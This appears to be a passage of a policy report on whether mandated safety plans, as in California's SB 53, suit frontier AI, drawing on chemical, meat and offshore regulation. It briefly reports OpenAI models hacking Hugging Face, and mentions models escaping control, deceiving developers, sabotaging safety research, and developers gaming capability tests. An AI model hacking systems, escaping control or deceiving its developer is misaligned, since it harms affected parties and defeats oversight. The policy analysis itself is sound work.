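Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania studied accidents directly. Coglianese and Nash report that he analysed nearly 2,000 accidents across more than 15,000 chemical facilities, and found that economic conditions, regulation and community factors all had an important influence on accident and injury rates. This helps explain why some plants are safer than others, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planning. There is also little to measure, because at least 13,000 of those facilities had no accident in the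 data, and most accidents that do happen are much less severe than Bhopal.

One finding suggests that a planning rule can make things worse. A 1998 study of chemical risk management plans, which the National Academies cite, found that some smaller firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site so that they held too little for the rule to apply. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage. An evaluator who counted accidents only at the plants covered by the rule would miss any at the new location and might conclude that the rule was working.

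British facilities with environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more than similar facilities without them, but they had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions, according to research that Coglianese and Nash summarise. An evaluator who measured success by training and record-keeping would have found the systems effective.

### Rare disasters

When disasters are rare, it is hard to tell from their frequency whether a planning law works. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, at random, and a planning law cuts that rate in half. The chance of a decade with no disaster is about 37% without the law and 61% with it, so a decade without one would be unsurprising either way. Even if the law had no effect, there would be about a 5% chance of three decades without a disaster, and by then the industry would have changed so much that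 comparing the periods before and after the law would mean little.

The Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 shows that safety rules can be weak even when the safety record is good. The blowout killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. It happened even though US rules had, since 1998, required companies with deepwater projects to submit a plan summarising how they would identify and reduce the risk of an uncontrolled release. Many observers had thought US offshore regulation was working well, and President Obama had said only weeks earlier that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. The National Academies note that the weaknesses of the rules were apparent in theory before the disaster but had not yet appeared in the incident data.

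After the disaster, the US government made offshore operators set up full safety management systems. The effect of this rule is hard to isolate because most offshore drilling contractors are international firms that also work under other countries' planning rules. A British company that had run such a system at home for years might have changed little when the US rule took effect. An evaluation has to measure the improvement over what firms were already doing, which is much harder than checking that they now have a system.

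Because disasters were rare, Norway's offshore regulator tracked events that could lead to one, such as gas leaks, fires and losses of well control. It combined its safety data into a single index of major-accident risk. By 2018 the index suggested that the chance of a major accident had fallen by about 50% in a decade. There were too few actual disasters to check this against, and the committee could not say how much of the fall, if any, came from the planning rules.

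The timing further weakens the Norwegian figure as evidence for planning. Norway had made planning central to its offshore regime more than two decades before the committee wrote. The index fell when the planning rules were already long established, so it isn't a comparison of Norway with and without them. The regulator was also, in effect, evaluating its own work.

The National Academies committee looked for other estimates and found very few. Bennear's study of toxic chemicals was the only one it knew of that could support a causal connection between a planning rule and better outcomes. In the report's closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, the committee complains that claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking.

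### How strong the evidence is

| Harm | Outcome measured | Comparison | Main rival explanations | Evidence that planning helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Pounds that plants reported | Plants in states with and without planning laws, over time | State advice and grants, fear of bans, the Clean Air Act | Fairly strong, for about six years |
| Food poisoning | Cases of illness | Before and after | *Salmonella* limits in the same meat rule, inspection, general trends | Weak |
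| Chemical accidents | Insurance claims for damage | Before and after | A second federal rule, the industry's own code, recovery from a bad period | Weak |
| Major offshore accidents | A regulator's index of lesser incidents and other safety data | A ten-year trend under existing rules | New technology, general trends | Very weak |

The grades are for the strength of the evidence, not for how well the laws work. OSHA's rule may have prevented several disasters without anyone ever knowing, or it may have prevented none. The toxic chemical result doesn't show which is true, because preventing explosions differs from reducing chemical use in that managers may never find out whether their plan was any good, whereas a cut in chemical use shows up in the next year's purchasing bill.

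Even for pollution, where the evidence is best, specialists have been cautious. Coglianese and Nash recommend that policymakers seriously consider management-based strategies, but they judge the results too small and unreliable for these strategies to be "the mainstay of society's approach to environmental protection". Many participants at their conference thought the largest improvements required big capital investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead a firm to either. Coglianese and Nash also leave open whether the benefits justify the costs. One participant guessed that the paperwork for the EPA's accident rule cost companies tens of millions of dollars a year.

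Their judgement may be slightly too harsh on planning mandates, because it also covers voluntary programmes, which did worse than the laws. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a later review by Bennear and Coglianese, points in the same general direction. It looks at a broader group of policies, including emissions trading, and finds that many can work to some degree, with gains that are marginal and "at times only potential". It isn't independent support, though, because Coglianese contributed to both.

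The rules already in place when planning laws were added also matter. Coglianese and Nash wrote about an area where technology and performance standards had already cut pollution substantially, and planning was a way to reduce what remained. Regulators of offshore drilling and pipelines also combined planning rules with specific requirements for known hazards in all four countries that the National Academies studied.

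## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions that favour planning mandates

We can't tell from the evaluations whether a planning mandate suits frontier AI, because the best of them concerns a harm that factories measure every year. But Coglianese and Lazer developed a theory of when a government does better to require plans than to prescribe methods or results, and their conditions are specific enough to compare with the AI industry.

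### The two-by-two framework

Officials have limited time and money to research, write and enforce rules, so the best kind of rule is the one that reaches a given goal at the lowest cost to the government and firms. If these resources were unlimited, any kind would do, even a technology standard, which officials could make endlessly detailed and revise whenever the technology changed. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best kind depends mainly on two things.

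One factor is how much it costs the government to measure a firm's output, meaning the harm or benefit that the firm passes on to the public. A close proxy is good enough. For example, officials can calculate how much carbon dioxide a power station emits from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector on every chimney.

The other condition is how alike the regulated firms are. An industry counts as homogeneous only if most of its firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable. Identical firms that replaced their methods every year would therefore count as heterogeneous.

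| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ, or technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Government can measure the output cheaply | Technology standard or performance standard | Performance standard |
| Government can't measure the output cheaply | Technology standard | Planning mandate |

When officials can measure results cheaply, a performance standard usually costs less than a technology standard, since each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. When measurement is expensive but the firms are alike, officials can research one good method and require every firm to use it. Planning mandates suit the remaining case, where officials can neither check results cheaply nor name one method that suits every firm.

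Food processing belongs in that cell. The US Food and Drug Administration observed that no two juice processors use the same source of ingredients or the same technique, even when they make comparable products. Laboratories can test food for bacteria, but perishable food sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and no laboratory test exists for chemical accidents.

The framework also assumes firms have private information. Coglianese and Lazer suppose that a firm can generally work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can. Otherwise there would be little reason to delegate the planning. A plant's managers know the weaknesses of their staff and equipment and can foresee how a new machine will affect the production line. But they can leave a hazard out of the plan if they doubt an inspector would find it.

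An industry can meet all these conditions and still benefit little from a planning mandate. Coglianese and Lazer point out that whatever stops officials from setting technology and performance standards may also stop them from recognising good management. Officials who can't measure safety will have trouble telling a safe plan from an unsafe one.

### How much frontier developers differ

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules. Their examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, social media feeds that showed a teenager material about suicide, and software that mislabelled photographs of Black people. No single design rule could have prevented all three, but the frontier laws mostly cover other products and harms.

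The companies that those laws do cover, perhaps five to eight in California's case according to Brookings, have much more in common. They train large language models in two main stages: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the same graph for Anthropic's models. A meat plant that makes sausages and one that makes frozen pizza could not compare their production lines so directly.

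Pachocki listed comparison between companies as a difficulty. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it minor because a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts on which to score every company's models.

The uses of frontier models vary far more than the ways companies make them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the only features common to all uses of a general-purpose system are technical ones, such as its size, which reveal little about any particular danger. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be broad but shallow, and the paper recommends regulating uses instead. This objection is stronger against a law that covers every harm than against SB 53, which names a few extreme ones. A developer can test whether a model helps with biological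 weapons without knowing how else customers will use it.

The better argument for heterogeneity is that training methods change over time. Pretraining once took 90–99% of the computing power used to train a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, on text written by other models, and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A technology standard that covered only pretraining would have treated the two models almost identically.

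The pace of change has also increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, an annual review of a rule would have to cover what used to be two years of progress.

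Coglianese and Lazer consider change over time enough to make an industry heterogeneous. But such change calls for a different remedy from differences between firms. No single rule will suit thousands of plants that all work differently, even on the day officials publish it, but a rule for a few developers that work in similar ways could suit them all until it becomes outdated. An agency that could rewrite its rules quickly enough might therefore rely less on planning, or do without it. California is not set up to rewrite its rules that quickly. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the state relies on recommendations to the legislature even to update its definitions, whereas New York's law includes rulemaking power.

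### What developers know, and what nobody knows

Developers know a great deal that officials don't about their unreleased models, failed experiments, internal test results and how they divide their computing power. Kaplan says that companies rarely share data even on pretraining loss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that Governor Newsom commissioned, found "systemic opacity" in the industry. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what goes on inside AI companies, and proposes to publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes.

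Even an outsider with good access may be unable to pass on what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence. A planning mandate is attractive in such cases because the company can use the confidential facts in its own plan without publishing them.

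Other gaps are harder to fill because the developer doesn't have the answer either. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about what it meant. Full disclosure would not have resolved that uncertainty.

The science of what kills *Salmonella* is public, and managers of a meat plant add their knowledge of that plant. In frontier AI, much of the general science is still missing. Bommasani and colleagues note that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation, and Coglianese and Crum describe research on making models' internal workings understandable as still in progress. So developers know much more than officials, but they may still be far from knowing how to prevent a catastrophe.

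A planning duty could narrow this gap if it made developers investigate questions they would otherwise neglect. Coglianese and Crum hope that it would force companies to define vague harms more clearly. That seems plausible for harms that a few months of testing could clarify, but less so for problems that the whole field has failed to solve, where a plan may only record the developer's best guess.

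This uncertainty can make it hard to tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold in its own plan. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses if its models' capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In late 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Neither reading is unreasonable, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times extends well below and well above two, and its baseline period may not match the one in the policy. An attorney general trying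 to enforce the policy under SB 53 would face the same problem, even though the threshold includes a number.

### Whether tests can stand in for catastrophes

Catastrophe is the output that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, and officials can't measure how much a developer has contributed to an event that hasn't happened. But Coglianese and Lazer allow for proxies, so whether frontier AI meets the condition depends on whether something measurable tracks the risk closely enough.

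Computing power is the easiest proxy to check, but it tracks capability less reliably than fuel use tracks carbon dioxide emissions. Chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a tonne of coal produces, while developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws. A reply notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. The state laws would not treat a model below the threshold as a frontier model, however capable it was, although its developer would still be covered if it had trained another model above the threshold.

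Pretraining loss is closer to capability. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. This would be a kind of performance standard. Larsen and colleagues explain how a company could cheat. Researchers often express loss as "perplexity", which rises when a model gives low probability to the text that comes next. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, and it might be unclear whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

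An honest company could also stay within the limit and improve its models by other means. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as one part of a larger set of rules, and think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case because it involves a concrete number. If they are right, the limit may constrain a company more than a plan with no measured target would, even though the measurement is imperfect.

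Direct tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring the harms in the statutes, but they measure only part of the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that safety engineers usually define risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, and distinguish the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A high score on a biology test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, but not how many people would try or how often the safeguards would stop them.

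Many developers also assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. A model that gives useful advice on making a toxin might add a lot of risk compared with a textbook, but almost none compared with a rival's model that gives the same advice. Two developers could therefore honestly report very different results for identical models, so officials would have to set a single baseline before they could set a common limit.

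*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for performance standards anyway. It proposes that governments hold a public debate on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, as aviation did when it settled on one in a billion, and then require developers to show that they meet those rates. No major jurisdiction has chosen such a rate, and almost all current AI standards cover process.

Testing can feasibly verify that a model meets a limit on its failure rate only if the limit isn't extremely low. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which is practical for a chatbot. For a limit of one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion. The test questions must also resemble what users will ask, and a person who wants a weapon will keep searching for unusual wording that gets past the safeguards. A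 standard could therefore limit how often a model answers a defined set of dangerous requests, but meeting it wouldn't show that the model will never contribute to a catastrophe.

Tests may improve. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that most human activities lack agreed measures of performance, but expects usable measures for at least some autonomous AI to emerge in the longer term. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills frontier models need for AI research have become harder to measure as those skills have improved.

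### The argument over minimum standards

Coglianese and Crum object to fixed rules because officials would have to know in advance which actions or outcomes are right. A ban on using race as a variable, for instance, might not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from postcodes. The ban might also stop a developer from finding and correcting the bias. They would rather have each company keep its AI on a "leash" of continuous human oversight, with stricter requirements for more dangerous systems.

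Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for lacking verification, thinks plans need an external standard. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. It also claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is true of the US state laws, but the EU's code requires signatories to keep risks acceptable.

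*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint for a federal law, would keep developers' published frameworks but have the government set minimum standards for them. Each framework would have to cover five areas, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers would have to define their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, and explain why their tests were sufficient. Government examiners would check separately whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the standards. The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on company practice, government analysis and independent research.

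The two sides are closer than their language suggests. ARI wants developers to keep writing their own plans. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves, and they would consider official approval of plans for riskier systems. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the government can know. ARI's approach makes more sense for a few similar developers than for the whole AI industry.

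ARI also proposes that the minimum should never fall. Developers could relax a particular technical safeguard if safety science allowed it, but they could not give the public a smaller margin of safety than before. That would stop companies from quietly lowering their standards. But enforcing the rule would require measuring the margin of safety, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the regulator chose a poor test in the first cycle, the rule could also make that test hard to abandon.

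Coglianese and Lazer describe a trade-off between consistent enforcement and flexibility. Inspectors can't enforce vague planning requirements consistently, but very specific ones take away the flexibility that made planning worthwhile. Some regulators write general binding rules and publish detailed guidance that firms may depart from if they can justify their alternative. The EU has done something similar with its code, while the US states have mostly written only the general rules.

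### A plan backed by a measured floor

US meat rules combine hazard plans with performance standards that limit *Salmonella*. Bacteria tests alone would be too weak, because inspectors can sample only a little of the meat and contamination can vary within a batch. The plan covers every batch, and the tests can reveal when a plan that seems sound fails in practice.

Coglianese and Lazer report that, in early results, *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60% after the rules took effect, depending on the type of meat. Over the same period, officials reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. If contamination fell while so many of the reviewed plans had gaps, the *Salmonella* limits may explain much of the drop. But imperfect plans may also have helped, and the 47 plants were less than 1% of the total, so these figures can't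 separate the effect of the limits from that of the plans.

In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled in *Supreme Beef Processors v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded the department's authority, partly because it counted bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI law with a measured minimum standard would need to give its regulator clear power to set one, and the standard should be based on something the developer controls. A developer has much more control over how its model responds in a test than over what criminals later do with the answers.

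Coglianese and Lazer suggest dividing a problem into parts and choosing an instrument for each. For frontier AI, officials could cap how often a model helps with a secret set of dangerous biology requests, since testers can measure that now. They could prescribe some basic precautions against the theft of model weights, since the companies have similar assets to protect. They would still have to rely on the developer's plan for risks where neither a good test nor a proven method exists, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

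A minimum standard for AI would probably be less reliable than the one for meat. A plant that wants less *Salmonella* in its samples generally has to produce cleaner meat. A developer could train a model to refuse the questions on a test while leaving it willing to answer similar ones, so officials would have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. The law would also have to state that passing the test doesn't excuse a developer from the rest of its plan, or developers could do only what is needed to pass.

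### The verdict on each condition

Frontier AI partly meets the heterogeneity condition. The technology changes fast enough to make detailed technology standards risky, but the leading developers are similar enough that a common rule could work where the regulator can keep it up to date. The theory therefore supports planning mandates less strongly for frontier AI than for food or chemicals.

Frontier AI also partly meets the private information condition. Developers know far more than officials about their own models, which is a good reason to make them do the planning. But they may not know enough about the most important risks to write a plan that works, and a law can't fill that gap just by requiring them to disclose what they know.

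Frontier AI meets the condition that outcomes are hard to measure, at least when the outcome is a catastrophe. Tests for some dangerous capabilities are good enough to support a minimum standard alongside a required plan, but not to replace the plan. The state laws require a plan but set no minimum standard, so they depend more than the meat rules did on whether developers plan well.

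## What changes when a law covers a handful of developers

Since the state laws set no minimum standard, how well they work depends a lot on whether anyone notices a weak plan. Weak plans are hard to spot when there are thousands to review. OSHA's process safety rule for chemical plants applies to more than 25,000 facilities, and the EPA's risk management rule to more than 15,000. The AI laws apply to so few companies that one official could read every frontier AI framework in a few weeks.

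### Which companies the laws cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that 5 to 10 US firms build frontier systems. Brookings estimated 5 to 8 for SB 53, and the experts who drafted the EU code assumed 5 to 15. These are informed guesses. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so nobody outside a company can check whether it exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations.

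The developers covered by the state laws are probably OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which all train their own large models and have enough revenue, alone or with their affiliates. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test. Both have signed the EU code, as has the French company Mistral AI, but signing doesn't show that a company has trained a model above the American threshold.

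If an official needs a week to read a safety plan properly, reading one plan for each of OSHA's 25,000 facilities would take that official about 500 years. Reading eight AI frameworks would take two months. Even if each framework took ten weeks, two officials could read all eight within a year.

### Approving, collecting or inspecting plans

With so few plans, a regulator has options that were impractical for the large programmes. It can approve each plan before the company relies on it, collect the plans without approving them, or inspect later to see what the company did.

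Prior approval makes most sense for decisions that a company can't reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, so learning afterwards that its danger threshold was too high does little good. The US government set a precedent by approving security plans for high-risk chemical sites one at a time. Through prior approval, a company also learns early whether its plan is good enough.

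An official who approves a plan takes on some responsibility for it, and a developer whose plan fails will point to the approval. Frameworks also change often. If every revision needed approval, even improvements would be delayed, and officials under pressure to clear the queue might stop reading closely. A regulator could also approve a framework in January and learn nothing about the model that the company finishes in June. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 addressed models directly, calling for governments to have the authority to block risky ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). A government could have that power without approving any plans.

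Collecting plans takes less work than reaching a decision on each one, and the EU does this by requiring signatories to send in their full frameworks. Officials can then compare the frameworks and ask why one company tests for something that another ignores. California's officials can compare only the redacted versions that companies publish.

Inspection is the only one of these options that checks what developers do. If a developer commits in its framework to a round of tests before each release, an inspector can ask for the results and check the dates. FSIS inspects meat plants this way, but a developer can't recall stolen weights as a plant can often recall a bad batch.

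Combining these would probably work better than using any one alone. A developer could file its framework and start following it after, say, 30 days unless the regulator objected, and the regulator could spend the rest of the year on inspections. But the regulator would need grounds for objecting, and the US state laws don't set a standard for an adequate framework.

### Reading a plan is easier than judging it

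American meat inspectors had better access than any AI regulator is likely to get, because the law put them in every plant. Yet when officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, mostly incomplete hazard analyses. If the officials picked plants they already suspected, the rate across the industry was lower, but inspectors had still been working in those 44 plants without getting their plans fixed.

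One likely reason is that an inspector can check a thermometer against the critical limit in the plan, but can notice that the plan omits a hazard only by thinking of the hazard independently. More frequent visits don't help much with that. The Food and Drug Administration, which requires similar plans from seafood processors, visits only periodically, so its inspectors have the same problem and fewer chances to notice an omission.

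Some omissions are easier to find when a law covers only a few firms. If seven frameworks discuss the risk that a model sabotages safety research and the eighth doesn't, a careful reader will notice. Comparing frameworks won't reveal a hazard that all eight companies have missed, and they may well miss the same hazards because they use similar methods.

So the quality of the readers matters more than their number. California has divided the work among several bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, must set up a way to report incidents, review developers' reports, and receive their summaries of risks from internal use. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and the attorney general brings cases. SB 53 doesn't give any of them the job of evaluating frameworks.

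New York's office can draw on staff at the Department of Financial Services, who are used to examining large, complicated companies with fast-changing products, but not AI. The office also charges developers fees, which make its budget less dependent on the legislature.

The EU's AI Office is the closest of these bodies to a specialist regulator, and it receives the most information, through Model Reports. It also has the most work, because it covers more models and supervises the transparency and copyright rules for general-purpose AI.

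All of these offices and the companies they oversee recruit from the same small pool of experts. For example, the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, the report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, show that one member of the writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Hiring even five such people could change what a regulator in California is able to notice.

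Expertise wouldn't remove all uncertainty, since even METR's specialists remained uncertain after studying one question at one company. METR negotiated the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on material that Anthropic had redacted. A state office could use the same arrangement to publish its judgment of a framework without revealing the confidential material behind it.

### Too few companies for statistics

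Bennear had about 31,000 plants to compare, but anyone evaluating SB 53 will have about eight companies and no similar group not covered by the law.

Suppose each of eight developers has a 10% chance of a serious incident in any year, and a planning mandate cuts that to 5%. Over five years, the expected number of incidents falls from four to two. But if the law had no effect, there would still be about a 22% chance of two or fewer incidents. In an industry of 25,000 facilities with the same risks, the mandate would reduce incidents from about 2,500 a year to about 1,250, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

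An average effect from the older laws also can't be assumed to hold for each AI company. Bennear's 30% could mean that every plant improved by that much, or that half improved by 60% and the rest ignored the law. The difference hardly matters for pollution, because a pound of solvent saved at one factory offsets a pound released at another. With catastrophic risk, however, one careless developer could cause the disaster that the others worked to prevent.

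When a law covers only a few developers, an evaluator can follow each company's decisions in detail, which would be impossible with thousands of plants. If a developer delayed a release, for example, the evaluator could find out whether the framework required the delay, whether the company had added that rule because of the law, and whether anyone inside had argued for ignoring it. Eight such histories would be too few to estimate a percentage effect, but they could show whether the planning duty had changed any decisions. Ziosi and colleagues see generating evidence as a main purpose of SB 53, and the law is best placed to generate evidence of this kind. California would have to ask for it, though, because published frameworks and quarterly summaries don't record a company's internal arguments before it acted.

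### Bargaining power

Frontier developers write their own bills, while a single meat plant has little influence over food law. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law among members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

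Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might even have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The word "imminent" supports that criticism, because a model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years poses a serious risk that would be hard to call imminent on the day of release.

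Companies sometimes use their influence to seek stricter rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company may want strict rules because it fears the technology, or because the rules will also bind its rivals. Either way, legislators rely on the companies they regulate for much of their technical advice.

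Size also affects enforcement. If FSIS stops production at one plant, shops can buy meat elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a frontier system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. They compare the danger of its failure to that of a large bank's. A regulator might hesitate to switch off such a system because of that danger. The threat of a shutdown is more believable before release, when nobody depends on the model yet.

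### What the compute threshold leaves out

According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. This may put many of Anthropic's models outside SB 53, though not the company itself.

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. One model above the threshold is enough to qualify, and nothing in the definition ends a company's status if its later models are smaller. A commenter replying to backslashN's forum post guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold, which would make Anthropic a large frontier developer. If every Claude model were below the threshold, the company would have no duties under SB 53.

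The duties themselves apply model by model:

| Duty in SB 53 | The developer's model above 10^26 | The same developer's model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for catastrophic risk | Must cover the model | Need not cover the model |
| Public report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Required | Encouraged |

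Even the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from frontier models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped someone kill 60 people with a biological weapon, the deaths would fall outside that definition.

SB 53 counts later training too, so a developer can't get below the compute threshold by moving work out of the first training run. For example, a model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier model. Anthropic's figure also includes later training, according to backslashN, so it can fairly be compared with the threshold.

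Other cases are less clear. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that produced synthetic training data or went into a failed run that the developer had to restart. They also ask what happens if a company trains a new model below the threshold using a better design that came from a model above it. SB 53 doesn't directly answer these questions. A company that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one could argue that the small one is a new model, and that the computing used to train the large one doesn't count.

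In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated the main weakness of compute thresholds. Their example was OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each question, and computing used to answer questions doesn't count as training. They also noted that developers can run dozens or hundreds of small models together. A compute threshold applies to each model separately, however capable the group is.

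The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

A lower threshold might not have closed that gap. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if a catastrophic risk results in harm, or if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows such a risk has grown. A break-in that hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion might not meet any of these conditions, whatever the size of the model.

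Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would match the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. But a lower threshold would also become outdated as training methods improve. The same reply to backslashN suggests that methods that became available in 2026 may get about three times as much from the same amount of computing. If gains of that size came every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset roughly two years of them.

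### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use company size to decide who has to comply. In their sample wording, the law would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this with finance, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the institution. Drug regulators work product by product, but a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

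They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a bad release. Two models could also be more dangerous together, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weak but can explain how to make a pathogen.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A spending test does not create this incentive, because whether a company is covered does not depend on what it finds.

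Spending also seems likely to remain a useful test for the leading firms for longer than compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Not all of that money goes on research, but at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, Anthropic would fall below a $1 billion research spending threshold only if research made up less than about a fortieth of the total. A spending test would also cover a start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing, which the state laws excuse from writing a framework because it has no revenue.

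A company could try to split its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious in such a small industry. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to firms well behind the frontier, and admit that they don't have a very good answer to it. Anthropic's figures strengthen this objection. If a leading company can reach the frontier with less computing than outsiders thought possible, a smaller one may later reach the same point while spending less than any sensible legal threshold.

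They also describe a compromise in which training one large model brings a company under the law, which then covers all of the company's risky activities. SB 53 also covers a company once it trains one large model, but most of its duties apply only to the individual models above the computing threshold. California could fix much of the problem by extending those duties to a covered developer's most capable models, regardless of how much computing they used. The developer already knows which models those are, and the state wouldn't have to choose a new threshold.

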